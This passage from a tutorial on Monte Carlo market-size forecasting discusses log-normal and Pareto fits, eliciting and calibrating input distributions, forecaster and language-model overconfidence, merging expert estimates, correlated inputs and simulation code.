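The dispute over cities is easier to judge because both sides used the same data. In 2004 Jan Eeckhout reported that a log-normal with μ = 7.28 and σ = 1.75 fits all 25,359 places in the 2000 US census. Levy (2009), in *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, objected that the top 0.6% of cities, about 150 places with more than 23% of the population, follow a power law, with an estimated exponent of 1.35. Eeckhout (2009), in a reply with the same title, answered that the largest cities lie within the confidence bands of the log-normal fit, that logarithmic plots exaggerate small discrepancies at the top, and that researchers who are free to choose where the tail begins can pick a cutoff that suits their hypothesis.

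The bands are the weak part of this reply. They come from the Lilliefors test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted share of cities below any given size. With 25,359 cities, the test allows a gap of 0.0056, or 142 places in the ranking. The census had about 150 cities with more than 163,000 people, which is only 0.0059 of the sample. Even a fitted curve that predicted no cities of that size would barely exceed the limit, so passing the test is almost no evidence about them. The actual fitted curve predicts about 90 such cities, and its largest city would typically have about 1.7 million people, while New York had 8 million.

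Malevergne and colleagues settled most of the argument with a test designed to distinguish a Pareto tail from a log-normal one. They found that the largest 1,000 or so cities, which hold more than half the population, follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.4 ± 0.1, and that a log-normal fits smaller places better. Ioannides and Skouras (2013), in *US city size distribution*, put the switch from log-normal to Pareto at a population of about 60,290 and the Pareto exponent at 1.25.

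Eeckhout's objection to cutoffs still partly holds. Bergs (2026), in *A bend point analysis tool*, finds the existing methods for locating the bend complex and not fully conclusive, and notes that the two distributions may overlap continuously, leaving no exact threshold to find. Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. Puente-Ajovín, Ramos and Sanz-Gracia (2023), in *Is there a universal parametric city size distribution?*, studied 70 countries and rejected a single log-normal in 53.5% of cases, including every country with at least 3,181 cities. A mixture of three log-normals passed every test, but it has eight parameters, and they warn that it may overfit.

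Economists usually describe incomes in a similar way, with a log-normal for most of the population and a Pareto for the richest few per cent. Levy suggested that the hybrid found in cities might also describe income and wealth. *Explaining Zipf's Law by Rapid Growth* (Arata, Yoshikawa and Okamoto, 2025) supports the Pareto part of that description. It finds a Pareto tail in more than 20 million Japanese tax returns a year, and another in the sales of Japanese firms.

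### Why the body can fit when the top 1% does not

Part of the reason is statistical. If a fitting method weights all observations equally, the top 1% have only 1% of the influence on μ and σ. The fitted curve in the tail therefore depends mostly on data from outside the tail.

The theory is also weakest in the far tail. The central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution well after a moderate number of shocks, but the far tail may need many more. Arata and colleagues find that yearly growth rates, measured as logarithms, have tails heavier than an exponential. A firm that reaches the very top has therefore usually had one extraordinary year and ordinary growth in its other years. This is the same single-big-jump effect that made one country dominate an extreme two-country total, but on the logarithmic scale. Their data on firm age fit this account, since Zipf's law is clearest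 among younger firms, while the sales of older firms are closer to log-normal, as the theorem predicts after more years of shocks.

Log-normal and Pareto distributions can be hard to tell apart until far into the upper tail. Here is revenue in the worked example's market under its log-normal distribution and under a Pareto distribution with the same median and 95th percentile. The Pareto exponent is 1.36, close to the values for American city sizes.

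| Percentile of yearly revenue | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | $400 million | $400 million |
| 90th | $1.50 billion | $1.31 billion |
| 95th | $2.18 billion | $2.18 billion |
| 99th | $4.4 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 99.9th | $9.7 billion | $39.1 billion |

Between the median and the 95th percentile, the Pareto curve is below the log-normal, but never by more than about a fifth. At the 99.9th percentile, it is four times as high as the log-normal. A forecaster's median and 95th percentile are not enough to choose between them, and a sample of 1,000 comparable markets would contain, on average, only one case beyond the 99.9th percentile. The comparison is meaningful only above the median, because this Pareto distribution has a minimum revenue of $240 million.

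### From many firms to one market

Data on firms show how many there are of each size. A forecaster can use this spread of sizes as a belief about one firm only when they know nothing about it except that it was picked at random from the list. For an American employer picked this way, a log-normal with a σ of 1.74 is about right, except that it has too few very large firms. A forecaster who learns that the firm is a bank with forty branches should use a much narrower distribution, and the Census data don't imply that that distribution is log-normal.

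The forecaster in the worked example has specific information about the market's customers, adoption and prices, so that market is even less like a random pick. A log-normal spread across firms therefore doesn't imply that the uncertainty about the market's total is log-normal. For the same reason, the Pareto tail of city sizes doesn't refute a log-normal forecast.

The better argument is that the forecaster calculates the total by multiplying uncertain factors, so Gibrat's argument applies to the factors in the formula instead of the years of growth. That argument assumes many factors, whereas this formula has only three, and spend per buyer alone supplies two-thirds of the log variance. Even so, the central limit theorem is already a good guide to the 90% interval, though a poor one to the extremes. If each input keeps its σ but has a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale, with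 no tails, the 90% interval for revenue is $74 million to $2.16 billion, compared with $73 million to $2.18 billion for log-normal inputs. The 99.9th percentile, however, falls from $9.7 billion with log-normal inputs to $5.3 billion.

The case for log-normal inputs also requires errors to be proportional to the quantity being estimated. A forecaster should be about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two about a market of 4,000 customers as about one of 4 million. This is plausible for guesses about price or adoption, which people tend to get wrong by percentages. It is less plausible for a count with a fixed error, such as a customer list that omits about 500 names whatever its length, and it can't hold for a quantity that may be negative or is close to a ceiling.

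There is little direct evidence on this point. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Revenue Forecast of SMEs*, built a system at Ant Financial that forecasts the logarithm of a small firm's revenue and treats the error as normal, which makes the error in revenue proportional. They justify this by showing that revenues are close to log-normal, but they plot the spread across firms, which again doesn't show how the error in a single forecast is distributed. They also observe that smaller firms have more variable revenue because their business is less stable, so their system estimates a separate σ for each firm, which allows the proportional error to be larger for some firms than for others. A forecaster with past forecasts and their outcomes could check both points by taking the logarithm of each outcome divided by its forecast, and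 comparing the spread for small markets with the spread for large ones.

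## Setting the input distributions from data and judgement

A forecaster can set an input's median and log standard deviation from data, judgement, or both. Data should come first where they exist, because people who state a range from judgement alone usually make it much too narrow.

### Fitting to data

Suppose the forecaster finds six comparable software markets, in which the average yearly spend per buyer was $320, $600, $850, $1,200, $1,900 and $2,900. The natural logarithms of these figures are 5.77, 6.40, 6.75, 7.09, 7.55 and 7.97. Their mean is 6.92, so the fitted median is e^6.92, or about $1,010. The forecaster then squares each logarithm's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by five (one less than the number of markets) and takes the square root. This gives a σ of 0.80 and a 90% interval from about $270 to $3,750.

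That interval is too narrow because it treats the median and σ as known, when they are estimated from only six markets. A seventh market will differ from the true average of the logarithms, and the forecaster's estimate of that average is also somewhat off. Allowing for both errors multiplies the spread by √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of markets. The estimate of σ is uncertain too, so the 1.645 in the interval formula is replaced by the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, which is 2.015 for six markets. The 90% interval then becomes $180 to $5,700. The full correction for samples of different sizes is shown below.

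| Comparable markets in the sample | Multiply the fitted σ by |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.17 |
| 30 | 1.05 |

Using a log-normal with the enlarged σ, here 1.05, is better for the simulation than drawing the logarithm from the t distribution, whose heavy tails would give spend per buyer an infinite mean.

This method assumes that the new market comes from the same distribution as the other six. Those six may be a biased sample, because a product that never found customers has no spending figure to collect.

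A survey of the market itself needs different treatment, because the input is the average across buyers. If 400 firms answered the earlier survey, which had an average of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $3,000 between customers, the standard error of the average is $3,000/√400 = $150. This corresponds to a σ of 0.15, but the worked market has a σ of 0.84 for this input. Since independent log variances add, the forecaster must be attributing a σ of √(0.84² − 0.15²), or about 0.83, to errors that shift spending for all buyers together, and has to set that figure by judgement.

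### Asking for percentiles

The usual way to set a distribution from judgement is to ask for a low, a middle and a high value, each with a stated chance that the input falls below it. Asking for the "lowest plausible" and "highest plausible" values is too vague, because one person may mean a 1-in-10 chance of a more extreme value and another 1 in 1,000. If the low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the formula given earlier converts them into a median and a σ.

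Before accepting the numbers, the forecaster should check that a spend per buyer below $250 would be as surprising as one above $4,000. If the first seems unlikely and the second nearly impossible, the two figures are not the 5th and 95th percentiles of the same belief. To check the width of the interval, the forecaster can imagine choosing between two bets for the same prize. One wins if the true value lies inside the interval, and the other wins if a spun wheel lands on a winning area that covers 90% of it. The choice should be hard. Most people prefer the wheel, which means that their interval is too narrow.

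It also helps to look at values nobody asked about. *Uncertainty in our financial model assumptions*, a tutorial that simulates the sales of a household product, starts from 90, 100 and 120 million potential households as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. It plots the draws and asks whether the forecaster really believes in the small chance of 145 million that appears in the right tail. If not, the percentiles have to change. (Those three values are not symmetric in ratios, so no log-normal fits them. The tutorial uses a more flexible distribution with a floor and a ceiling.)

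The way people are asked for a range affects how often it contains the true value. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. When people gave a single range that they were 80% sure of, it contained the answer 39% of the time. When they gave the two ends separately, each with a 90% chance of being on the right side of the answer, the range contained it 57% of the time, although the two requests are logically the same. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports their explanation that estimating each end separately makes people draw on more evidence.

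In a dissertation, Haran went further and divided the whole range of possible values into bins, and people gave each bin a probability so that the total was 100%. Intervals built from these answers had significantly higher hit rates than either direct 90% intervals or separate 5th and 95th percentiles. For spend per buyer, the bins might be divided at $250, $500, $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000. The worked market's log-normal gives the six bins probabilities of 5%, 16%, 29%, 29%, 16% and 5%, from lowest to highest. A forecaster who fills them in very differently has the wrong median, σ or distribution family.

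### How often stated intervals hold

Psychologists have tested such intervals for more than half a century. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982, online 2013), Alpert and Raiffa asked people for percentiles of quantities they did not know. According to *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), each person gave a lower and an upper quartile, which together form an interval that should contain the true value half the time. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, cite this work among the studies in which 90% intervals contained the answer less than half the time.

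To test whether findings from trivia questions apply to professionals in their own field, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego about both the IT industry and the university. They report that 90% intervals typically contain the true value about 50% of the time, and experts did no better than novices. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which raised the hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much. Expert intervals are still more useful, since a narrow interval near the truth is better than a wide one far from it, but the stated 90% is no more reliable when it comes from an expert.

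Soll, Palley and colleagues argue in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know their knowledge is limited but are overconfident because they fail to widen their distributions to allow for it. A market forecaster may reproduce the spread of past markets quite well but forget to add the uncertainty about whether that spread applies. The small-sample correction repairs the same omission in distributions estimated from data.

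Economic forecasters do somewhat better, at least at short range. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared forecasters' squared errors for output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 with the variances implied by their stated probabilities. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the implied variance, so the standard deviations needed to be 1.4 to 2 times as large. Less than a year ahead, the forecasters were slightly too cautious. The margins of error are wide, and for inflation they never exclude perfect calibration. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), another analysis of the same kind of survey, covering 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, found greater overconfidence, with 53% confidence but only 23% accuracy.

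Forecasters can now also ask a language model for an interval, but in early tests these intervals contained the true value far less often than they should. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models on rough-estimation questions, and the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time on average. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs. The 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, and longer reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

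*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the test closest to market sizing. It tested eleven models on 1,000 numerical questions from the news, such as the size of the year's silver shortage, and let them search older articles before answering. Their 90% intervals contained the true answer between 61.5% and 79.1% of the time. For most models, coverage was above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10 but below 65% when it was above 100,000, and market sizes are nearly always large numbers.

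The most favourable evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), in which six AI models predicted the results of economics experiments from the researchers' advance plans. For five of the models, the 80% intervals contained the actual result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, the figure was 65.3%.

For comparison, each hit rate can be converted into the factor by which σ must grow. If errors are normally distributed around the stated middle, a 90% interval that contains the outcome only half the time extends 0.674 standard deviations to each side instead of 1.645, so σ must be multiplied by 1.645/0.674 = 2.44.

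| Test | Stated | Actual | Multiply σ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soll and Klayman, single range | 80% | 39% | 2.5 |
| Soll and Klayman, separate ends | 80% | 57% | 1.6 |
| McKenzie and colleagues, typical result | 90% | about 50% | 2.4 |
| Epstein and colleagues, average of models | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Hobor and colleagues, eleven models | 95% | 9–44% | 3.4–17 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, eleven models | 90% | 61.5–79.1% | 1.3–1.9 |
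| Vivalt, GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% | 1.4 |
| Vivalt, five other models | 80% | 74.7–82.9% | 0.9–1.1 |

In the news test, GPT-5.1's 90% intervals contained the true value 74.6% of the time, so they were again too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. Good calibration was therefore probably not much easier to achieve on the experiments than on the news, and the other models' better results look like real progress. But this progress doesn't carry over to every task. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, every model's 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five models Vivalt found to be well calibrated, managed only 46%, though on few tasks.

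### What overconfidence costs the worked market

If the forecaster in the worked market example is as overconfident as the typical person in these experiments, the three stated 90% intervals are really 50% intervals. Every input's σ must then grow by a factor of 2.44, which raises the σ of revenue from 1.03 to 2.52.

| Yearly revenue | Intervals taken at their word | Every σ × 2.44 |
|---|---|---|
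| Median | $400 million | $400 million |
| 90% interval | $73 million to $2.18 billion | $6.4 million to $25 billion |
| Chance of less than $200 million | 25% | 39% |
| Mean | $681 million | about $9.5 billion |

Widening the distribution leaves the median unchanged but raises the chance of missing the $200 million threshold by 14 percentage points, which could well change the decision to enter. The mean rises fourteenfold, and half of the new mean comes from outcomes above $226 billion a year, which have a combined probability of 0.6%. No one believes that a single kind of business software could earn that much. The widened distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty fairly well in the middle but is unrealistic in the upper tail, so after a correction of this size it is safer to report percentiles than the mean, or to cap revenue.

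A factor of 2.44 is probably too large for an input when someone has spent a month researching it and has estimated each end of its range separately. A factor between 1.5 and 2 would fit both the separate-ends experiment and the longer-range economic forecasts, and would put the mean between $1.3 billion and $3.4 billion. The correction applies only to the judged part of an input. The 0.15 from the survey's sampling error is calculated, so it needs no widening.

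### Training and widening rules

According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, extensive practice can make people less overconfident if the feedback is clear and immediate, but such feedback is rare in everyday life. A market forecaster may wait five years to learn whether one forecast was right, so trainers use quizzes instead. *Does "calibrated probability assessment" training work?* describes a course by the consultant Douglas Hubbard in which students give 90% intervals for facts such as the air distance from Los Angeles to New York, then immediately see how many of their intervals contained the right answer. Hubbard's own data suggest that trainees improve, including at forecasting future events, but a trainer's records are weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

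*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a controlled comparison over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. But the forecasters gave probabilities of events rather than intervals for quantities, and an improvement of this size would not raise a 50% hit rate to 90%.

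The alternative is to widen the forecaster's intervals afterwards, using a record of past errors. Conformal prediction is the most developed version of this. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of each model's answers and divided each error by the width of the stated interval. They then found the value that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed, and used it to rebuild the intervals for the remaining questions. Coverage rose close to 95% for most combinations of model and topic. Epstein and colleagues got 99% intervals that contained the true value 99% of the time. Their Winkler score, which penalises an interval for its width and for missing the true value, fell by 54%, so the improvement in coverage outweighed the extra width.

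A forecaster can do the same by hand, on the logarithmic scale. For each past input whose true value is now known, the forecaster takes the logarithm of the outcome divided by the stated median, ignores its sign, and divides it by the logarithm of the stated error factor. If the error factor was 4 and the outcome was ten times the median, the result is ln 10/ln 4 = 1.66. A 90% interval requires at least nine past inputs. With nine, the multiplier is the largest result, and with nineteen it is the second largest. The guarantee also depends on the new input being of the same kind as the old ones, which is doubtful when the old ones described mature products and the new one describes a product that doesn't exist yet.

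Of these remedies, stretching has the strongest evidence on intervals themselves, though that evidence comes from language models. Few companies keep the records it needs. Those without them can ask for each end of the interval separately, which adds no expense and recovers part of the shortfall.

### Merging several sources

Two experts estimate spend per buyer. One gives a median of $500 and a 90% interval from $250 to $1,000, and the other gives a median of $2,000 and a 90% interval from $1,000 to $4,000. Both estimates correspond to log-normal distributions with a σ of 0.42. The forecaster can merge the distributions by averaging their log parameters or by averaging their probabilities.

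Averaging the log parameters means taking the mean of the two experts' μ's and the mean of their σ's. Averaging probabilities means giving each possible value the average of the two experts' probabilities for it. A simulation can do this easily by choosing one of the two experts with equal probability for each draw, then sampling from that expert's distribution.

| Spend per buyer | Averaged log parameters | Averaged probabilities |
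|---|---|---|
| Median | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% interval | $500 to $2,000 | $290 to $3,430 |
| Mean | $1,093 | $1,366 |
| Resulting 90% interval for revenue | $120 million to $1.33 billion | $78 million to $2.0 billion |

Averaging the experts' parameters gives a merged σ of 0.42 however far apart the experts are. Even if their medians were $50 and $20,000, the merged interval would still run from $500 to $2,000. Averaging their probabilities preserves the disagreement, which is better here. If both intervals were well calibrated and the experts' errors were independent, their medians would differ by a factor of four or more only about 2% of the time, so at least one expert is probably overconfident.

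Averaging probabilities also has a drawback, because the merged curve has two humps. On a logarithmic scale, it is only half as high at $1,000 as at either expert's median, although the experts may well settle on $1,000 after talking. It is therefore worth finding out why they disagree before merging their estimates, since one may have been thinking of small firms and the other of banks. If the experts roughly agree, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

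### A documented example

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists every input distribution of its simulation, with sources. The simulation examines whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress speed itself up, even without more computing hardware or human researchers. In the model, this requires two ratios to exceed 1. The "efficiency returns" are the growth of AI's efficiency divided by the growth of research labour. The "capability returns" measure how quickly AI takes over research tasks that previously only people could do. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws.

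| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
| Growth in the length of task AI can complete, per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
| Growth of research labour, per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
| Tail index of task lengths (lower means more work in long tasks) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
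| Share of the growth in task length due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
| Ease of substituting one research task for another | 0.61 | 0.00–0.83 | uniform |

The evidence for each input determines the choice of distribution. The two log-normal inputs are positive rates with published confidence intervals, which give a centre and a width. The length of task that AI can manage doubles every 131 days, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days. Each end of the interval differs from the centre by a factor of about 1.23, which matches a log-normal because it is symmetric in ratios.

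A log-uniform distribution is flat on the logarithmic scale, so any two ranges with the same ratio between their ends are equally likely. It suits a positive quantity that has competing estimates but no confidence interval around the best one. The top of the range for research labour comes from a definition that also counts the computing used for experiments, and the bottom is set below the central estimate by the same ratio as the top is above it. For the tail index, one end of the range comes from fitting the same formula with a lower cutoff, and the other from fitting it to another set of tasks.

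The uniform inputs are flat on the ordinary scale. One is a share, which cannot exceed 1. The other has a range that starts at zero, which has no logarithm, so neither a log-normal nor a log-uniform distribution could include it.

Flat distributions rule out everything beyond their ends, which is a much stronger assumption than a 90% interval. Their medians also need not match the central values. The median of the tail index is √(0.52 × 1.87) = 0.99, not 1.31, and that of the substitution input is about 0.42, not 0.61. This mismatch is the main reason why the capability returns are 3.45 when calculated from the central values but have a median of only 2.01 in the simulation. Readers could easily mistake the gap for an effect of uncertainty.

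The efficiency input combines four published growth rates. Three are close together, at 1.17, 0.99 and 0.92 a year, and the fourth is much lower, at 0.09. (A rate of 1.17 means growth by a factor of e^1.17, or 3.2, each year.) Tadepalli gives half the weight to 1.17, which comes closest to measuring the intended quantity, and a sixth to each of the others. The input is a single log-normal whose median is the weighted average of the rates, 0.92, and whose σ is the weighted average of their log standard deviations, 0.40.

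Tadepalli calls this a linear pool, but it averages the sources' parameters, whereas a linear pool usually averages their probabilities. The width of the resulting log-normal therefore doesn't depend on how far the outlier is from the other sources. Under this single log-normal, the probability of a rate below 0.42 is less than 3%. Averaging the four sources' probabilities with the same weights raises it to about 18%, nearly all from the source with an estimate of 0.09, and widens the 95% range to 0.07 to 2.5.

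Averaging the probabilities has little effect on the paper's main question. The efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of the published draws and would do so in about 57% with averaged probabilities, because the threshold lies near the middle of the distribution and the change is mostly in the tails. The result is more sensitive to changes in the centre. Averaging the logarithms of the rates, as one would to combine the log parameters of the four sources, gives a median of 0.71 instead of 0.92, and the share above 1 drops to about a third. A single low estimate of 0.09, with a weight of one sixth, can cause this drop because it is very far from 1 in ratio, though not in difference. Whether that estimate measures the same quantity as the other three therefore matters more than the choice of formula.

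### When a log-normal is the wrong family

A log-normal distribution has no upper limit, so it can produce shares above 100%. If the share of customers who buy had a median of 40% and a σ of 0.84, its 90% interval would run from 10% to 160%, and about 14% of draws would exceed 100%. Capping those draws at 100% would leave about 14% of cases in which every customer buys. The logit-normal distribution is a better choice. It applies the bell curve to the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of the logarithm of the share, p. With the same median and a σ of 0.84 on the log-odds, the 90% interval runs from 14% to 73%, and no draw can reach 100%.

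A beta distribution also stays between 0 and 1, and it is convenient when the evidence is a count. If 8 of 20 firms in a trial bought the product, and all shares seemed equally likely beforehand, the result is a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 13, a mean of 41% and a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Like the survey's standard error, this standard deviation covers only sampling error. In the worked example, the share has a log-normal distribution with a median of 10% and a σ of 0.42. Its chance of exceeding 100% is about 1 in 40 million, so the lack of an upper limit makes almost no difference.

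Profit can be negative, so the forecaster should give revenue and costs their own distributions and subtract costs from revenue in each draw. Growth rates can also be negative, so the log-normal should be fitted to the growth factor, which cannot be. A forecaster who expects sales to change by between −15% and +30%, with a median of +5%, can write these as factors of 0.85, 1.30 and 1.05. The median is about 1.24 times the low end, and the high end is about 1.24 times the median, so a log-normal with a σ of 0.13 fits the factor well. Tadepalli gives the efficiency growth rate itself a log-normal, which assumes that efficiency never falls. That is reasonable for a technology, since nobody has to adopt a worse method, but it would be a mistake for a market's sales.

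A log-normal also never produces zero. If there is a 20% chance that the new software never launches, because it doesn't work or a regulator forbids it, the simulation should draw a separate random number and set revenue to zero in a fifth of the draws. For the market in the worked example, this lowers mean revenue to $545 million, the median to about $290 million and the 5th percentile to zero, and it raises the chance of revenue below $200 million from 25% to 40%.

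Widening the log-normal to account for the risk of failure would also raise its upper end, because σ controls the spread in both directions. To get the same 40% chance of missing $200 million while keeping the median at $400 million, the forecaster would have to set σ to about 2.8, which would raise the 95th percentile from $2.18 billion to about $37 billion.

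## Drawing the samples, linking the inputs and choosing how many

Once every input has a distribution, a program of about fifteen lines can run the simulation. The forecaster still has to decide whether the inputs move together and how many draws to take. In the worked example, linking the inputs can nearly double the upper end of the market's 90% interval, while going beyond 10,000 draws typically moves that upper end by only about 2%.

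### From random numbers to revenue

Computers calculate random numbers with a pseudo-random generator. The generator starts from a seed, which is any whole number the user picks, and produces a long sequence of values between 0 and 1 that passes statistical tests for randomness. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a colleague who knows the seed can reproduce a forecast exactly. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) sets out a standard Monte Carlo procedure for measurement errors and warns that the results are statistically valid only if the generator has suitable properties.

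The program then turns each value u into the matching percentile of a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For u = 0.31, the percentile is −0.496. The program multiplies this by the input's σ, adds its μ and exponentiates the result to get the log-normal draw. For potential customers, −0.496 × 0.421 = −0.209, and 4 million × e^(−0.209) is 3.25 million, the value in the first draw of the worked market.

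Programs run much faster if they handle whole columns of draws instead of repeating these steps in a loop. NumPy, a numerical library for the Python language, produces a whole column of log-normal draws with one command, which takes μ and σ. Here is the worked market in pseudocode:

```
rng     = random_generator(seed = 2026)
n       = 10000
median  = [4000000, 0.10, 1000]     # customers, share, spend
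factor  = [2, 2, 4]                 # error factors
mu      = log(median)
sigma   = log(factor) / 1.645
R       = [[1, 0, 0],               # correlations between
           [0, 1, 0],               # the logs of the inputs
           [0, 0, 1]]               # (here: none)
L       = cholesky(R)               # lower triangle
e       = rng.normal(n rows, 3 columns)
z       = e * transpose(L)          # matrix product
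x       = exp(mu + sigma * z)
revenue = x[col 1] * x[col 2] * x[col 3]
save(x, revenue)
print(mean(revenue), percentiles(revenue, 5, 50, 95))
print(share of revenue below 200000000)
```

The lines with R and L have no effect while the inputs are independent, but they will link the inputs later. Saving every draw lets the forecaster answer new questions, such as the chance of exceeding $1 billion, without rerunning the program.

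Stored draws also keep a quantity consistent when a formula uses it twice. *Folk Wisdom*, a set of programming notes, tests this by taking an uncertain a and setting b = 2a and c = b/a. The result c should equal 2, but a program that draws a afresh each time gives a spread of values. In the worked market, dividing revenue by potential customers should leave share × spend, with a median of $100 per potential customer and a 90% interval of $21 to $471. With a second, separate draw for customers, the interval widens to between $16 and $626.

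### Checking the program

Here is how closely a correct program should reproduce the exact solution of the worked market.

| Result of 10,000 draws | Exact value | Range for 95% of correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ln(revenue) | 19.807 | 19.787 to 19.827 |
| Standard deviation of ln(revenue) | 1.032 | 1.018 to 1.047 |
| 5th percentile | $73 million | $70 million to $76 million |
| Median | $400 million | $390 million to $410 million |
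| 95th percentile | $2.18 billion | $2.09 billion to $2.28 billion |
| Mean | $681 million | $663 million to $700 million |
| Share below $200 million | 25.1% | 24.2% to 25.9% |

A correct program will occasionally produce a figure slightly outside its range, so one such figure is not a concern. The first two rows are the most useful for finding mistakes. If someone enters log variances where the program expects log standard deviations, the standard deviation of ln(revenue) comes out at 0.75 instead of 1.03, but the median is still correct.

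Simulation is a poor way to check a formula to many decimal places. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. In the numerical examples, the future improvement in AI is log-normal, and a firm that waits deploys only if the improvement is large enough to cover the cost. Tewari compared the exact formula for the average payoff with numerical integration for 48 combinations of parameters, and the largest difference was below 10⁻¹⁴. A simulation needs a hundred times as many draws for each further correct digit, so it would need something like 10²⁸ draws to match that accuracy.

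Tewari used simulation, with two million draws, to check how the values respond to a small change in expected progress. The runs before and after the change used the same random numbers, which makes the comparison much more precise because most of the sampling error is the same in both runs and cancels. Suppose the forecaster wants to know how much a 10% higher median spend would reduce the chance of missing $200 million. The exact answer is 2.8 percentage points. With separate random numbers for each run of 10,000 draws, the estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points. Using the same seed for both runs reduces the standard error to 0.17 points, which would otherwise take about 13 times as many draws.

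### Spreadsheet add-ins, Guesstimate and Squiggle

Few business forecasters write their own simulation programs. *Crystal Ball Professional Introductory Tutorial* (Goldman, 2002) shows how to run a simulation with Crystal Ball, an add-in for Microsoft Excel. The user replaces the values in uncertain cells with distributions, marks the result cell and chooses the number of draws, called trials in Crystal Ball.

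The tutorial's example is a cable company considering interactive television. A conventional spreadsheet valued the project at $51 million, but only about 11% of 2,000 trials reached that figure, and about 40% showed a loss. Much of the difference arises because the spreadsheet used most likely values. Goldman puts the market share for 2008 between 0% and 35%, with 25% most likely. A triangular distribution with those values has a mean of only 20%. The distributions for the previous four years also have means below their most likely values.

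Crystal Ball accepts percentiles in place of a mean and standard deviation, so a forecaster can enter a 90% interval. Oracle's *Using Alternate Parameter Sets* warns that percentiles don't always work for highly skewed distributions.

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Guesstimate, a web-based spreadsheet, takes 5,000 samples for each uncertain expression and multiplies two cells by multiplying their samples pairwise. It uses simulation even for products with an exact solution, because simulation works with many more formulas and distributions. For the worked market, 5,000 samples give a standard error of about 2% for the mean and 3% for the 95th percentile. A forecaster who is unsure of a parameter such as σ can give it a distribution of its own. Guesstimate's *Distributions* explains that the program then draws one value for each sampled parameter.

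Squiggle is a small programming language for estimates. In Squiggle, "250 to 4000" means a log-normal distribution with that 90% interval, and the worked market takes one line:

```
(2000000 to 8000000) * (0.05 to 0.2) * (250 to 4000)
```

Squiggle's documentation page *Dist* explains that the language stores distributions as sets of samples unless the user asks for a symbolic version, which it keeps as a formula. The short notation is convenient, but it makes every such input log-normal whether or not that is suitable, and the line above does not show that the three inputs are independent.

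### When inputs move together

Independence is a strong assumption for the worked market. A higher price probably means fewer buyers, while an economic boom would raise both the number of buyers and what each one spends. Correlation measures such links on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the average product of two inputs' deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations.

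To find the effect on revenue, let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the deviations of the three log inputs from their means. The log of revenue deviates by D₁ + D₂ + D₃, and its variance is the average of that sum squared. Squaring gives D₁² + D₂² + D₃² plus twice each of the products D₁D₂, D₁D₃ and D₂D₃. The squares average to the log variances, and by the definition of correlation each product DᵢDⱼ averages to ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ. The log variance of revenue is therefore

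σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2(ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃)

The effect of correlation is also easier to calculate in doublings. The error factors of one, one and two doublings have squares that add up to 6. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair adds 2 × 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 2) = 5, so the combined error is √11, or about 3.32 doublings, which is a factor of almost 10. If only share and spend are correlated, at −0.5, the sum of squares is reduced by 2 instead, and the combined error is √4 = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4.

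| Correlation between the logs | σ of revenue | 90% interval | Mean | Chance of less than $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | $73 million to $2.18 billion | $681 million | 25% |
| 0.5 between every pair | 1.40 | $40 million to $4.0 billion | $1,062 million | 31% |
| −0.5 between share and spend | 0.84 | $100 million to $1.6 billion | $571 million | 21% |
| 1 between every pair | 1.69 | $25 million to $6.4 billion | $1,656 million | 34% |

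The median is $400 million in every row. The last row reproduces the low and high cases from the beginning of the forecast. Those cases would be a 90% interval if all three inputs always rose and fell together.

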